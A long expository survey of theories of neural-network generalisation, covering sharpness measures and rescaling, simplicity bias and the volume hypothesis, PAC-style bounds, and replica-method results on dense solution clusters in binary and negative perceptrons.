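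One measure of flatness is the volume of the whole connected region of low loss around a minimum. Dinh and colleagues proved that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, this volume is infinite around every minimum unless all the weights of a layer are zero, so by this measure these minima are all equally flat.

These examples prove that sharp weights can generalise, but not that every bad minimum can be made flat. Rescaling can flatten a minimum only so far. On the curve ab = 1, for example, the trace never falls below 2. Training also may not reach lopsided points such as (10, 0.1). Gradient descent with small steps keeps a² − b² nearly constant, so it ends at such a point only if it starts from similarly lopsided weights.

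The main reply is to measure sharpness in a way that rescaling does not affect. One method makes the noise proportional to each weight's size, which replaces the trace with Σ wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ. In the one-unit network this is a²b² + b²a², which equals 2 at every minimum. Keskar and colleagues used a box whose half-width is proportional to |wᵢ| + 1 rather than |wᵢ|, so rescaling still affects their measure. *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025) notes that normalised measures correlate with test error more robustly than raw sharpness does.

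Another method compares the curvature of the loss, given by its Hessian H, with the Fisher information matrix G, which measures how strongly a change in the weights alters the network's output. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) uses the trace of G⁻¹H and derives a PAC-Bayes bound that grows with it. The bound also worsens as the smallest eigenvalue of G shrinks. In a ReLU network, rescaling leaves the output unchanged, so that eigenvalue is zero and G⁻¹ does not exist. If the directions in which G is zero are left out, the trace is 1 at every minimum of the one-unit network, but the proof of the bound would need to change to allow this.

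A third method takes the smallest trace that any rescaling can achieve, which is again 2 for the one-unit network. All these measures give the same score to two networks that differ only by rescaling, so comparing the sharpness of different networks makes sense. The trace of G⁻¹H also stays the same at a minimum under any other smooth, invertible change of coordinates, because G and H change in the same way. The measures that scale the noise to the weights or take the smallest trace under rescaling can change, and Dinh and colleagues show that changes of coordinates can make sharp minima flat and flat minima sharp. None of these measures establishes whether flat weights generalise. In the three-weight perceptron, the good and bad solutions were equally flat, and *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) notes that earlier measures combining sharpness with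 norm explained little of the variation among trained networks.

### A theorem for multi-index data

*Flatness and Generalization* (Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar, 2026) proves a link between flatness and generalisation that still holds under rescaling. The proof assumes that the labels follow a multi-index model, which means they depend on the input only through a few hidden directions. The training set has d Gaussian inputs, each with d coordinates. The network has one hidden layer of m ≥ d units and an activation function such as ReLU or the square.

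For zero training loss, the trace of the Hessian is the mean squared length of the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Consider a ReLU unit with incoming weights of length 1 and outgoing weight a. Multiplying the incoming weights by α and dividing the outgoing weight by α changes the unit's contribution to

α²B₁ + a²B₂/α²

where B₁ and B₂ depend on the inputs. The best choice of α reduces this to 2|a|√(B₁B₂), which for Gaussian inputs is about √d · |a|. The smallest trace that rescaling can achieve is therefore about √d times the sum of the sizes of the outgoing weights.

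Vardhan and colleagues show that no solution can have a trace much below √d in the ReLU case. In the bad minima they consider, the hidden units point almost at right angles to the directions that determine the labels. The labels are effectively noise for such units, so fitting them requires large outgoing weights. Even after the best rescaling, the trace is at least of order d. With 10,000 examples, these bad minima are about 100 times sharper than the flattest possible solution, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

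Their main theorem is that the flattest solutions generalise, with an error that shrinks as the amount of data grows, when the labels are a sum of functions that each depend on a single direction in the input. The theorem also makes two demanding assumptions, that a two-layer network can approximate the true rule very closely and that the noise in the labels shrinks faster than 1/√(md). For 10,000 examples and 20,000 hidden units, that limit is about 1/14,000 of the size of the signal, up to a constant.

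The formal statement is also narrower than the summary "flattest interpolators always generalize". With incoming weights of length 1, it requires every outgoing weight to be below a specific constant divided by m. This guarantees a trace within a constant factor of the minimum, but the proof does not cover every solution whose trace is that close to the minimum. A network that reproduces the true rule with a single unit generalises perfectly but breaks the condition, because its one outgoing weight is too large.

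The same results show when bounds based on flatness become uninformative. A bound that covers all minima with a trace up to some limit must also hold for the worst of them. Once the limit reaches order d in the ReLU case, those minima include the misaligned ones, so the bound cannot guarantee a low test error. Heavy label noise has a similar effect because it makes every exact solution about as sharp as a bad one. Vardhan and colleagues add that some earlier bounds shrink only as d^(−1/d) in this setting, which is still 0.95 when d is 100.

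They tested the theory with 100 input coordinates, 500 examples and 5,000 hidden units. They drew incoming weights at a chosen angle to the true directions and solved for the flattest outgoing weights, rather than training the networks. The flattest solutions generalised in most cases, including all those where the labels were a sum over five directions. They failed to generalise for a ReLU network with a single true direction, where poorly aligned units could fit the data with small outgoing weights. They also failed when the labels depended on 50 directions through a rule that two-layer networks approximate badly.

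The theorem also depends on the inputs being Gaussian. Other researchers have constructed flattest solutions that do not generalise for inputs with coordinates of +1 and −1. Even where the theorem applies, Vardhan and colleagues know of no training method, including SAM, that is guaranteed to reach the flattest solutions outside a few special models.

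## The view that most fitting weights generalise

A possible explanation of generalisation, besides flatness, is that weights that generalise take up most of the volume of weight space that fits the training data. Almost any method of finding fitting weights would then find ones that generalise. On this view, networks generalise mostly because of their architecture (the arrangement of their units and layers), and gradient descent is mainly a fast way to search.

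### From weights to functions

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) starts from the map from each set of weights to the function it computes. The probability P(f) that randomly drawn weights compute a function f is the total volume of the weights that compute f.

In the perceptron with three weights of +1 or −1, each of the eight weight vectors computes a different function, so all functions have equal volume. A hidden layer changes this. Take the network a₁ tanh(u₁x) + a₂ tanh(u₂x), and let each weight be −1, 0 or 1. A unit is silent if either of its weights is zero, which is true of five of its nine settings. The network has 81 settings but computes only five functions:

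| Function | Settings | Share of volume |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 41% |
| tanh(x) | 20 | 25% |
| −tanh(x) | 20 | 25% |
| 2 tanh(x) | 4 | 5% |
| −2 tanh(x) | 4 | 5% |

Computing tanh(x) takes one active unit, so the other can have any of its five silent settings. Computing 2 tanh(x) takes both units, so that function has a fifth of the volume.

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured this bias in a network with seven inputs of 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and a yes-or-no output. The 128 possible inputs allow 2¹²⁸ functions, about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network can compute almost all of them. They drew up to ten billion random sets of weights and counted how often each function appeared. All the frequent functions were simple, meaning that their lists of 128 outputs were highly compressible. The r-th most frequent function had a probability of about 1/(89r). If that pattern holds for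 all functions, the most frequent one has a probability of about 1 per cent, and the rarest is some 39 orders of magnitude less likely. Most of this range is extrapolated, since ten billion draws cover only about ten orders of magnitude.

A general result about maps from inputs to outputs suggests the form of the bias:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is the complexity of f, roughly the length of its shortest description, and a and b depend on the map but not on f. The bound limits the volume of complex functions but does not prove that a given network is biased, as Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge, so the evidence for bias comes from the sampling. They found the same correlation between probability and simplicity in a four-layer image network, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images as inputs.

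### Gradient descent compared with random draws

A bias in random weights matters in practice only if training preserves it. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared, for each function, the probability that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) ends at that function with the probability that random weights compute it, given that they fit the training data. The second probability is the Bayesian posterior, with P(f) as the prior.

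In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell even from odd MNIST digits, using 10,000 training images. It was trained with SGD a million times from different random weights, and each run stopped when the training error first reached zero. Two networks counted as the same function if they labelled 100 test images identically, so 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, functions fit the training data. The same few tens of functions carried 90 per cent of the probability under both SGD and the Bayesian posterior. The average test error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the Bayesian posterior. Only about 167,000 of the 10³⁰ functions make three or fewer test errors, so picking a function uniformly at random would almost never find one.

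Mingard and colleagues calculated the Bayesian figures using a Gaussian process, because randomly sampling this network's weights would have taken far too long. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that matches random networks exactly only when their layers are infinitely wide. The agreement between SGD and the posterior weakened when the labels were noisy. With 20 per cent of the training labels randomised, the average error was 13.4 per cent for SGD and 5.8 per cent for the posterior. The functions that both methods found accounted for 99.3 per cent of the posterior probability but only 24.3 per cent of SGD's. Mingard and colleagues suggest that differences in volume dominate the outcome of training only when they are large enough to outweigh other influences, and noisy labels make them smaller.

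### How strong the bias must be

These results leave open whether simplicity causes good generalisation or merely accompanies it. To find out, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, varied the strength of the bias towards simple functions. They used deep tanh networks, in which increasing the spread of the random starting weights makes the functions more chaotic and weakens the bias. They compared ten-layer networks with spreads of 1 and 8 on the 128-input task, training on 64 inputs and testing on the other 64. The network with the weaker bias generalised much worse when the true function was simple, and both did badly when it was very complex.

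The weaker bias was still enormous by ordinary standards. With a spread of 8, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times more likely than the average function. This was not enough, because the number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), the total probability at complexity K is proportional to

2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1 − α)K)

At α = 1 the two factors cancel, and random weights are as likely to give a simple function as a complex one. At α = 0.9, random weights are about 1,000 times more likely to give a function of complexity 120 than one of complexity 20. The two factors nearly cancelled in the networks with a spread of 1 and in ReLU networks.

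Changing the spread also changes where gradient descent starts, which could itself affect generalisation. Mingard and colleagues partly addressed this by predicting the complexity of the trained functions without using any information about training. For each complexity K, they multiplied the total probability of functions of that complexity under random weights by (1 − ε)^d, the chance that a function with error ε fits d examples. They took ε from the most accurate functions of that complexity. The predictions matched the main trends in 1,000 training runs for both spreads. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the full calculation is impossible, test error also rose with the spread.

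Mingard and colleagues limit their claim to why networks generalise at all. They allow that SGD may add useful biases of its own, particularly by learning features of the data. They think this feature learning probably explains much of the advantage of neural networks on large datasets.

### The volume hypothesis and its versions

Let μ be the distribution of random starting weights, F the set of fitting weights and G the set of generalising weights. The volume hypothesis states that the ratio

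μ(F ∩ G) / μ(F)

is close to 1. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, define it in this way, as a claim about low test error among weights with zero training error. They distinguish it from claims about the size of the low-loss basin around a particular solution. The two can come apart. Suppose one bad basin has a volume of 10⁻²⁰, and 10,000 good basins have a volume of 10⁻²² each. The bad basin is the largest, yet the good ones make up 99 per cent of the fitting volume.

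The hypothesis explains why trained networks generalise only if we also assume that training reaches different regions roughly in proportion to their volume. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) sets out several versions of this assumption. In the strong, or Bayesian, version, the probability density of ending at weights w is proportional to ρ(w)e^(−L(w)), where L is the loss and ρ is the density of a prior related to the starting distribution. Two solutions with equal loss would then differ in probability density only if their prior densities differed.

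Scherlis and Belrose think this version is probably false for real networks. Gradient descent with suitable random noise samples from the Bayesian distribution only after an unrealistically long time. Ordinary gradient descent also gives the wrong distribution within a basin. For example, a bowl-shaped loss might have curvature 1 in one direction and 4 in another. Under gradient flow, the distance from the minimum in a direction of curvature λ shrinks as e^(−λt). If the starting weights have a spread of 1 in both directions, the spreads at time 3 are 0.05 and 0.000006, a ratio of about 8,000. The Bayesian spreads are 0.71 and 0.45. Noise of equal strength in all directions would correct this, but the noise in SGD is stronger in steep directions.

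Their basin version therefore applies only between basins. The probability of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the starting volume of the neighbourhood that contains it, however training distributes the weights inside. They also endorse a weaker version, which compares two low-loss regions A and B:

ln[P(A)/P(B)] = ln[μ(A)/μ(B)] + ln[c(A)/c(B)]

Here P is the probability that training ends in a region, and c is the factor by which training has raised or lowered the average density there. The weaker version requires only that the volume term be larger than the density term. If good weights have 10²⁰ times the volume of bad ones and training favours the bad ones by a factor of 10⁵, training is still 10¹⁵ times more likely to end in good weights. Pakman and colleagues found that training has an advantage over random draws when data are scarce, but that this advantage generally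 shrinks as the training set grows.

### The guarantee for guess and check

Guess and check draws weights at random until a draw fits the training data. It is hopelessly slow, but its result is a typical member of the fitting set, so a guarantee for it covers most of the fitting volume. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, prove such a guarantee. Let p be the probability that one random draw computes the true function, which supplies the labels. The argument runs as follows:

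1. Imagine drawing the whole sequence of random functions before seeing any data. The training set then determines only where in the sequence the procedure stops.
2. The true function fits any training set and appears after 1/p draws on average. The procedure is therefore choosing among roughly 1/p functions.
3. By the same argument as for short descriptions, called a union bound, the chance that any of these functions has test error above ε and still fits d random examples is at most (1/p)(1 − ε)^d, which is less than (1/p)e^(−εd).
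4. This is at most δ if d is at least (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ))/ε.

For p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this gives (69.3 + 4.6)/0.05, or about 1,480 examples. The formula does not include the number of weights in the network. Guess and check would need about 10³⁰ draws, but the number of examples grows only with the logarithm of that figure. −log₂ p corresponds to the description length, and p includes all the weights that compute the function, wherever they lie, rather than only those in a box around one solution.

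Since 1/p is only an average waiting time, the exact lemma allows for unlucky runs and requires (ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ))/ε examples, about 1,700 here. Buzaglo and colleagues use it to bound volume. With about 2,020 examples, there is a 99 per cent chance that weights with test error of 5 per cent or more take up less than 1 per cent of the fitting volume. Their share shrinks exponentially with more data, and with 5,000 examples the bound on it is below 2 × 10⁻¹³. A training method could then generalise badly only by favouring a tiny part of the fitting set. Deliberately poisoned networks show that this is possible, so the result does not by itself guarantee that gradient descent generalises.

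In practice nobody knows p. Valle Pérez and colleagues use a related PAC-Bayes bound that replaces p with the probability that random weights fit the training data. They estimate this probability with Gaussian processes. If it were e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ with 10,000 training examples, the average error of the fitting weights would be below about 10 per cent, with 99 per cent confidence. Applying the bound to trained networks also requires assuming that SGD samples the fitting weights almost uniformly.

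### Narrow teachers and redundant weights

The guarantee is useful only if p is not too small. Buzaglo and colleagues show that p is large enough when a narrow network, the teacher, computes the true function. The student is a wider network of the same depth, and each of its weights takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability.

With one hidden layer and no biases, a student computes the teacher's function if some of its units copy the teacher's and the rest have outgoing weights of zero. The incoming weights of the rest can then take any values. Suppose there are 100 inputs, the teacher has 5 hidden units, the student has 1,000, and Q is 16. Of the student's 101,000 weights, only the 500 incoming weights of the copied units and the 1,000 outgoing weights need particular values, so p is at least 16⁻¹⁵⁰⁰. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the lemma requires about 83,500 examples,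 while a bound based on all the student's weights would require 5.6 million.

In deeper networks, extra width constrains more weights, because every unit that copies the teacher also has incoming weights from the silent units below it, and these must be zero. The number of constrained weights then grows with the product of the teacher's and student's widths. If each unit has an adjustable multiplier, setting the multiplier and the bias to zero silences the unit, so each extra unit adds only about two constrained numbers.

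Buzaglo and colleagues illustrate the principle with computer programs written as strings of C bits, in which everything after the first "END" has no effect. Any bits can follow a program of k bits, so it accounts for 2^(C−k) of the 2^C strings. A string chosen uniformly at random therefore encodes that program with probability 2^(−k), which favours short programs. If the code allowed only one string per program, the preference would disappear. Redundancy helps because simple functions have more of it than complex ones. Swapping hidden units produces equal numbers of copies for simple and complex functions, so it does not create this preference.

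No one knows how narrow the teachers for real tasks are. For ImageNet, Buzaglo and colleagues consider a teacher with about 241,000 weights and an eighth as many channels per layer as ResNet18, a standard image network. They calculate that if such a teacher labelled the images perfectly, their bound would match ResNet18's test error of roughly 30 per cent, but they cannot check that one exists. Their version of the bound for continuous weights replaces Q with a margin, which requires every training example to lie some distance from the teacher's decision boundaries. For generic data such as Gaussian inputs, they found margins so small that this bound was no better than the one for Q values.

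### The charge of circularity

Whether weights generalise depends on the correct labels of unseen inputs, which neither the architecture nor the training set determines. For any network and training set, the fitting function with the largest volume in weight space would be wrong on every unseen input if the true function gave the opposite answers on those inputs. Pakman and colleagues therefore argue that, as a basic explanation, the volume hypothesis is "either tautological or ill-defined". Averaged over all possible true functions, no learning method does better than any other.

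They answer by treating the hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias. The volumes P(f) depend only on the architecture and the distribution of weights, so researchers can measure them before choosing a task. Whether a task's true function has a large volume is then a separate, factual question, and for some tasks it does not. On the 128-input task, a typical function has a probability of about 2⁻¹²⁸ or less. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the simple formula then requires at least 1,870 examples, but only 128 inputs exist. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that their network generalised poorly when the true function was complex.

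The explanation therefore depends partly on a fact about the world, that most functions people want networks to learn are simple. Mingard and colleagues cite evidence that MNIST and CIFAR-10 are relatively simple in this sense, and they take the success of neural networks across the sciences as a sign that much of nature is too.

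## The view that good weights form rare dense clusters

Physicists who study simpler networks have found that most solutions in their models are isolated points that generalise less well. Practical algorithms do not find these points, and instead end up in rare regions crowded with solutions. This is almost the opposite of the view that most fitting weights generalise, which would let training succeed by finding typical ones. Most of the evidence comes from the binary perceptron, the network of the three-weight example enlarged to N weights of +1 or −1, where N is very large.

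### Counting the solutions

In the late 1980s Elizabeth Gardner applied the statistical physics of disordered materials to the perceptron. Her approach treats each weight vector as a physical state and its number of training mistakes as the energy, so solutions are the states with zero energy. Suppose the perceptron has N weights and the training set has αN random inputs, so α is the number of examples per weight. Let Z be the number of weight vectors that fit them all. For large N, Z is typically about e^(Nφ), where φ, the entropy of solutions, is the average of ln Z divided by N. The entropy falls as α grows, and solutions run out where it reaches zero. With continuous weights, Z is a volume instead of a count, and is known as the Gardner volume.

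Averaging Z itself is easier but gives the wrong answer. With random labels, any weight vector gets each example right with probability ½, so the mean of Z is 2^N × 2^(−αN), which suggests that solutions exist up to α = 1. Rare training sets with unusually many solutions inflate this mean. If one training set in a million had a billion solutions and the rest had none, the mean would be 1,000, but a typical training set would have no solution.

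The average of ln Z avoids this problem. Malatesta sets out the standard way to compute it, the replica method:

1. Replace ln Z by (Zⁿ − 1)/n, which approaches ln Z as n goes to zero.
2. Treat n as a whole number for now. Zⁿ then counts the ways to choose n weight vectors, called replicas, that all fit the same training set.
3. Average over training sets. The result depends only on the overlap q between each pair of replicas, which is 1 for identical vectors and about 0 for unrelated ones.
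4. Assume that every pair has the same overlap, find the value of q that dominates for large N, and let n go to zero.

For the binary perceptron this gives

φ = −½q̂(1 − q) + ∫ ln[2 cosh(x√q̂)] Dx + α ∫ ln H(x√(q/(1 − q))) Dx

Here Dx means averaging over a standard normal variable x, H(z) is the probability that such a variable exceeds z, and q̂ is an auxiliary number that the calculation fixes along with q. The first two terms count weight vectors, and the last, which is negative, is the reduction from requiring them to fit the examples. Without examples, φ is ln 2, which corresponds to all 2^N weight vectors.

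The entropy reaches zero at α ≈ 0.833, where two random solutions still differ in about 22 per cent of their weights, so the solutions are still scattered when they run out. With continuous weights, the solutions form one convex region that shrinks to a point at α = 2.

Letting a whole number go to zero is not rigorous, but mathematicians have largely confirmed the result. Ding and Sun proved in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (2018) that solutions exist up to the predicted threshold, and *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (2024) proves the matching upper bound. Both proofs assume a numerical condition about an explicit function. *A note on the capacity of the binary perceptron* (2024) gives a complete proof of a slightly weaker upper bound, 0.847.

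Random labels follow no rule that a network could generalise, so the theory also considers labels generated by a teacher, a perceptron with random weights of +1 or −1 that always fits the data. Zecchina and Perrupato (2026), in *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions*, put the threshold for this case at about α = 1.25. There are exponentially many solutions below this threshold. Above it the teacher is the only solution, so any method that fits the data generalises perfectly.

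Below the threshold, the test error of a solution depends on its distance from the teacher. A solution that differs from the teacher in a fraction r of its weights has an error of arccos(1 − 2r)/π on random inputs, which is about 20 per cent for r = 0.1. The guarantee for guess and check is weak here, because the teacher is only one of 2^N equally likely weight vectors. Even with 1.25N examples, the union bound guarantees only that a typical solution has an error of at most about 43 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing labels at random.

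### Why typical solutions are isolated

A typical solution is one drawn uniformly at random from all solutions. There can also be exponentially many atypical solutions, but they are such a small fraction of the total that a random draw almost never produces one.

What surrounds a typical solution w depends on the stabilities of the examples. The stability of an example is its label times (w · x)/√N, which is positive when the output is correct, and the margin κ of w is the smallest stability in the training set. A typical solution has a margin of almost zero, since some of its examples lie very close to the boundary. A rough argument shows what happens when a small fraction r of the weights flips:

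1. Each stability shifts by a random amount of about 2√r.
2. A share of the examples proportional to √r has stabilities this small, and each of them has a fair chance of becoming a mistake. The new vector therefore still fits with probability of about e^(−cα√r N), where c is a constant.
3. There are about e^(N s(r)) ways to flip a fraction r of the weights, where s(r) = −r ln r − (1 − r) ln(1 − r).
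4. For small r, √r is much larger than s(r). At r = 0.0001, for example, √r is 0.01 and s(r) is about 0.001. However small α is, there is a distance below which the expected number of other solutions is close to zero.

Krauth and Mézard proposed in 1989 that typical solutions lie far apart, and Huang and Kabashima later used the replica method to derive that they are isolated. Proofs for the ordinary binary perceptron are very recent. *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (2026) shows that at most a share e^(−c√N) of solutions can be turned into another solution by flipping up to a fixed fraction of the N weights. *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (2026) states that isolation holds at every margin and every positive α.

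Isolated solutions should be very hard to find, since a search that moves in small steps has no signal to guide it towards one. Two results from 2026 support this for broad classes of algorithm. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* covers algorithms whose output changes little when the data change little. A slight change in the data can destroy an isolated solution, and the nearest replacement is far away, so an algorithm that relied on such solutions would have to change its output a lot. *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* covers algorithms that fix the weights one after another.

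Yet fast algorithms solve the binary perceptron up to α of about 0.75, and sometimes 0.77, according to *Rare dense solutions clusters in asymmetric binary perceptrons* (Stojnic, 2025). This is not far below the limit of 0.833.

### Local entropy

Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues offered an explanation in 2015, which Zecchina and Perrupato review. Besides the isolated solutions there are rare, dense clusters of solutions, and these are what the algorithms find. To detect the clusters, they used local entropy:

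S(w, r) = (1/N) ln 𝒩(w, r)

Here 𝒩(w, r) is the number of solutions that differ from w in a fraction r of the weights. An ordinary replica calculation gives every solution equal weight, so the isolated majority hides the clusters. Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues instead gave each solution w a probability proportional to

𝒩(w, r)^m = e^(mN S(w, r))

With m = 0 all solutions count equally, and a larger m favours those with many neighbours. If a million solutions have one neighbour each and ten have 1,000 each, the ten together have 0.001 per cent of the probability at m = 0, about 1 per cent at m = 1 and 91 per cent at m = 2.

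The reweighted calculation revealed solutions with exponentially many others close by, at every α below the threshold, both for random labels and for labels set by a teacher. These clustered solutions are exponentially rare, as *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* has since confirmed. When a teacher sets the labels, they also generalise better than typical solutions. Zecchina and Perrupato connect this to robustness, because a network that generalises should respond to a new input much as it does to a similar training example.

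The volume hypothesis fails in a related model with more weights than it needs. The student trains N binary weights on N fixed random features of D inputs, while the teacher has only D weights. As N increases for a fixed number of examples, solutions first become possible, but the dense clusters are disconnected and none of the tested algorithms finds a solution. With still more weights, the clusters merge and learning becomes easy. Even then, isolated solutions that generalise poorly far outnumber the dense ones, so guess and check would return an isolated solution, whereas practical algorithms reach the dense cluster.

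### High-margin solutions at the core

Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues (2021), in *Unveiling the structure of wide flat minima in neural networks*, found that looking around solutions with a large margin is a simpler way to find the clusters. At α = 0.5 the largest possible margin is about 0.42. Flipping 0.1 per cent of the weights shifts each stability with a standard deviation of about 0.06, so misclassifying any given example would take a shift of more than six standard deviations. Almost every weight vector that close to a maximum-margin solution is therefore also a solution.

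Their replica calculation at α = 0.5 shows how the surroundings change with the margin:

| Margin of the central solution | Other solutions around it |
|---|---|
| 0 | None nearby |
| Between 0 and about 0.03 | A small dense ball, then an empty shell |
| About 0.03 to 0.04 | Some at every distance, but with a dip in number outside the ball |
| About 0.04 to 0.42 | A number that rises steadily out to large distances |

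High-margin solutions are exponentially rarer than low-margin ones but lie closer together. Solutions of equal margin are still isolated from one another, and lower-margin solutions fill the space between them. A dense cluster therefore has high-margin solutions at its core and lower-margin ones further out. To check this, Baldassi and colleagues ran an algorithm that seeks the densest regions on ten problems with 2,001 weights. The local entropy around its solutions was only slightly higher than the theoretical value for maximum-margin solutions, so the densest regions probably lie close to maximum-margin solutions.

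A large margin also protects against noise in the inputs, but much less against a deliberate attack. With 10,000 inputs of ±1, random noise of size 0.1 in every input shifts a stability by about 0.1, well within a margin of 0.42. The attack of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every input in the most harmful direction, so a change of only 0.0042 per input can erase the whole margin. A tiny attack can therefore still change the answer of a solution at the core of a dense cluster.

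### Where the clusters break up

As α grows, solutions become rarer and the clusters shrink. At about α = 0.77 for random labels, and about 1.1 for labels from a teacher, the number of solutions stops rising steadily with distance, even around the solutions in the densest regions. Zecchina and Perrupato describe the conjecture that the clusters then split into disconnected pieces and learning becomes hard, although exponentially many solutions remain.

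The high-margin calculation gives a slightly lower estimate. In Malatesta's account, the dip appears at α ≈ 0.729 and an empty shell at about 0.748. Baldassi and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to their use of typical high-margin solutions instead of the densest ones. Stojnic, using a different mathematical technique, found that the local entropy breaks down between 0.77 and 0.78. The best solvers stop at 0.75 to 0.77. This agreement is the main evidence that these solvers depend on dense clusters, but it does not prove that no fast algorithm can go further. Stojnic points out that similar gaps between solutions do not prevent fast algorithms from finding shortest paths.

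More is proved for the symmetric binary perceptron, which has no labels and requires |w · x| ≤ κ√N for every input x, so a smaller κ is stricter here. *On the Atypical Solutions of the Symmetric Binary Perceptron* (Barbier, El Alaoui and colleagues, 2023) recounts a proof by Abbe, Li and Sly that wide clusters exist whenever solutions do. The paper also derives the local entropy around solutions that satisfy a stricter limit, for small α and under an assumption about how much the entropy varies between training sets. According to a numerical solution of the resulting formula, the number of solutions rises steadily with distance from these stricter solutions if κ is above about 1.43√(−α/ln α). One known algorithm provably works when κ is above a constant times √α, which is stricter by a logarithmic factor. Whether fast algorithms can work between these two thresholds is an open question.

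A dense neighbourhood may not be enough for an algorithm to reach a solution. In the symmetric model, a solution can have exponentially many neighbours that are isolated, and then no path of small steps leads through them. In *Finding the right path*, Barbier (2025) therefore requires the neighbours to have many neighbours too, and so on along a chain. A search algorithm designed to follow such chains found solutions up to roughly the theory's predicted limit. On this account, training depends on how well solutions connect, and local entropy is only a first approximation to that.

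### Algorithms that seek dense regions

The reweighted measure leads to a method called replicated training. If m is a whole number, 𝒩(w, r)^m counts the ways to choose m solutions at distance r from w. Favouring high local entropy is therefore the same as searching with m copies of a network tied to a common centre. Replicated training lowers each copy's loss while pulling it towards the average of all the copies, and strengthens the pull until the copies merge. Several copies cannot spread out at low loss in a narrow minimum, so they tend to settle in a wide one.

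Entropy-SGD, which Chaudhari and colleagues introduced in 2016, uses a single network with continuous weights. In place of the loss L(w) it minimises −F(w), where

F(w) = ln ∫ exp(−L(w′) − ½γ‖w − w′‖²) dw′

The integral measures how much low-loss space surrounds w, and a larger γ narrows the neighbourhood. The gradient of −F is γ(w − ⟨w′⟩), where ⟨w′⟩ is the average of the nearby weights, with low-loss weights counting most. Each update therefore has three steps:

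1. Start a second set of weights w′ at w and move it by gradient steps with added noise, while a pull of strength γ keeps it near w.
2. Keep a running average of w′.
3. Move w towards that average.

In one dimension, a minimum of curvature λ has a local entropy of −½ ln(λ + γ) plus a constant. With γ = 1, local entropy is about 2 lower at a minimum of curvature 100 than at one of curvature 1, which is equivalent to the sharper minimum having a loss about 2 higher. Local entropy is thus related to Hessian measures of sharpness, but it also depends on the loss further from the minimum.

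Zecchina, who helped develop several of these methods, and Perrupato write that algorithms inspired by this geometry perform exceptionally well. As with SAM, such success would show that seeking wide regions helps, but not that ordinary training succeeds for the same reason.

### Star-shaped solution sets

Solutions can be completely isolated only when weights are discrete. Continuous weights can move by arbitrarily small amounts, so it is more useful to ask whether their solutions connect. In the ordinary perceptron they do, because the solution set is convex and so contains the straight line between any two of its points. The question is harder for the negative perceptron, which allows examples to be on the wrong side of the boundary up to a limit, for instance by requiring every stability to be at least −0.5. Its weight vectors all have the same length, so they lie on a sphere. Each example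 removes a cap from the sphere, and the remaining set is not convex.

Annesi, Lauditi and colleagues (2023), in *The star-shaped space of solutions of the spherical negative perceptron*, calculated the training error along the straight line between two solutions, with each point on the line scaled back to the sphere. The scaling creates the barriers. Suppose two solutions have an overlap of 0.5 and both give some example a stability of −0.5, the lowest allowed. Their midpoint also gives it −0.5, but has only 0.87 of the required length. Scaling the midpoint up lowers the stability to −0.58, which is below the limit.

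A higher margin at one end can prevent this. If two solutions with overlap p have margins of −0.5 (the minimum) and k, the formula implies that the whole line between them is free of errors when k is greater than −0.5p. At α = 1, they found that this happens once k exceeds about −0.17. The overlap is then about 0.34, so a straight path of solutions joins two weight vectors that are about 70 degrees apart.

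Some high-margin solutions therefore connect in this way to almost all others, including typical ones, although two typical solutions never connect directly. A set with this property is called star-shaped. These high-margin solutions form its centre, or kernel, and typical solutions lie at the tips. Any two typical solutions are joined by a path that bends once, in the kernel.

In simulations, stochastic gradient descent with the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers, reached a central region where any two solutions connect directly. Simulated annealing, a slow random search, found nearly typical solutions, and the classic perceptron algorithm found even less robust ones. The star shape breaks down as α increases, at different values for different algorithms. Local entropy is also a weaker guide in the negative perceptron than in the binary perceptron. Malatesta notes that transitions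 in local entropy do not predict where algorithms fail, and that good algorithms appear to reach the limit beyond which no solutions exist.

### Sampling the solutions of a small network

In *Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network*, Zambon, Malatesta and colleagues (2025) looked for the same geometry in a network with a hidden layer. Their network had 1,000 inputs and 50 hidden ReLU units, each connected to its own 20 inputs. They trained only the 1,000 weights into the hidden layer and kept the output weights fixed at +1 or −1. Because each unit had different inputs, swapping units did not produce copies of a solution. The main experiments used random inputs and labels.

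Gradient descent is biased towards certain solutions, so Zambon and colleagues used hybrid Monte Carlo, which samples weights with probability proportional to e^(−U/T). U is the cross-entropy loss plus a small penalty on the length of the weight vector, and raising the temperature T makes the sampler more likely to visit weights with high loss. Each move gives the weights a random velocity, simulates them rolling like a ball across the loss surface, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that keeps the sampling probabilities correct. The gradient guides the motion, so the sampler can take long steps without raising the loss much.

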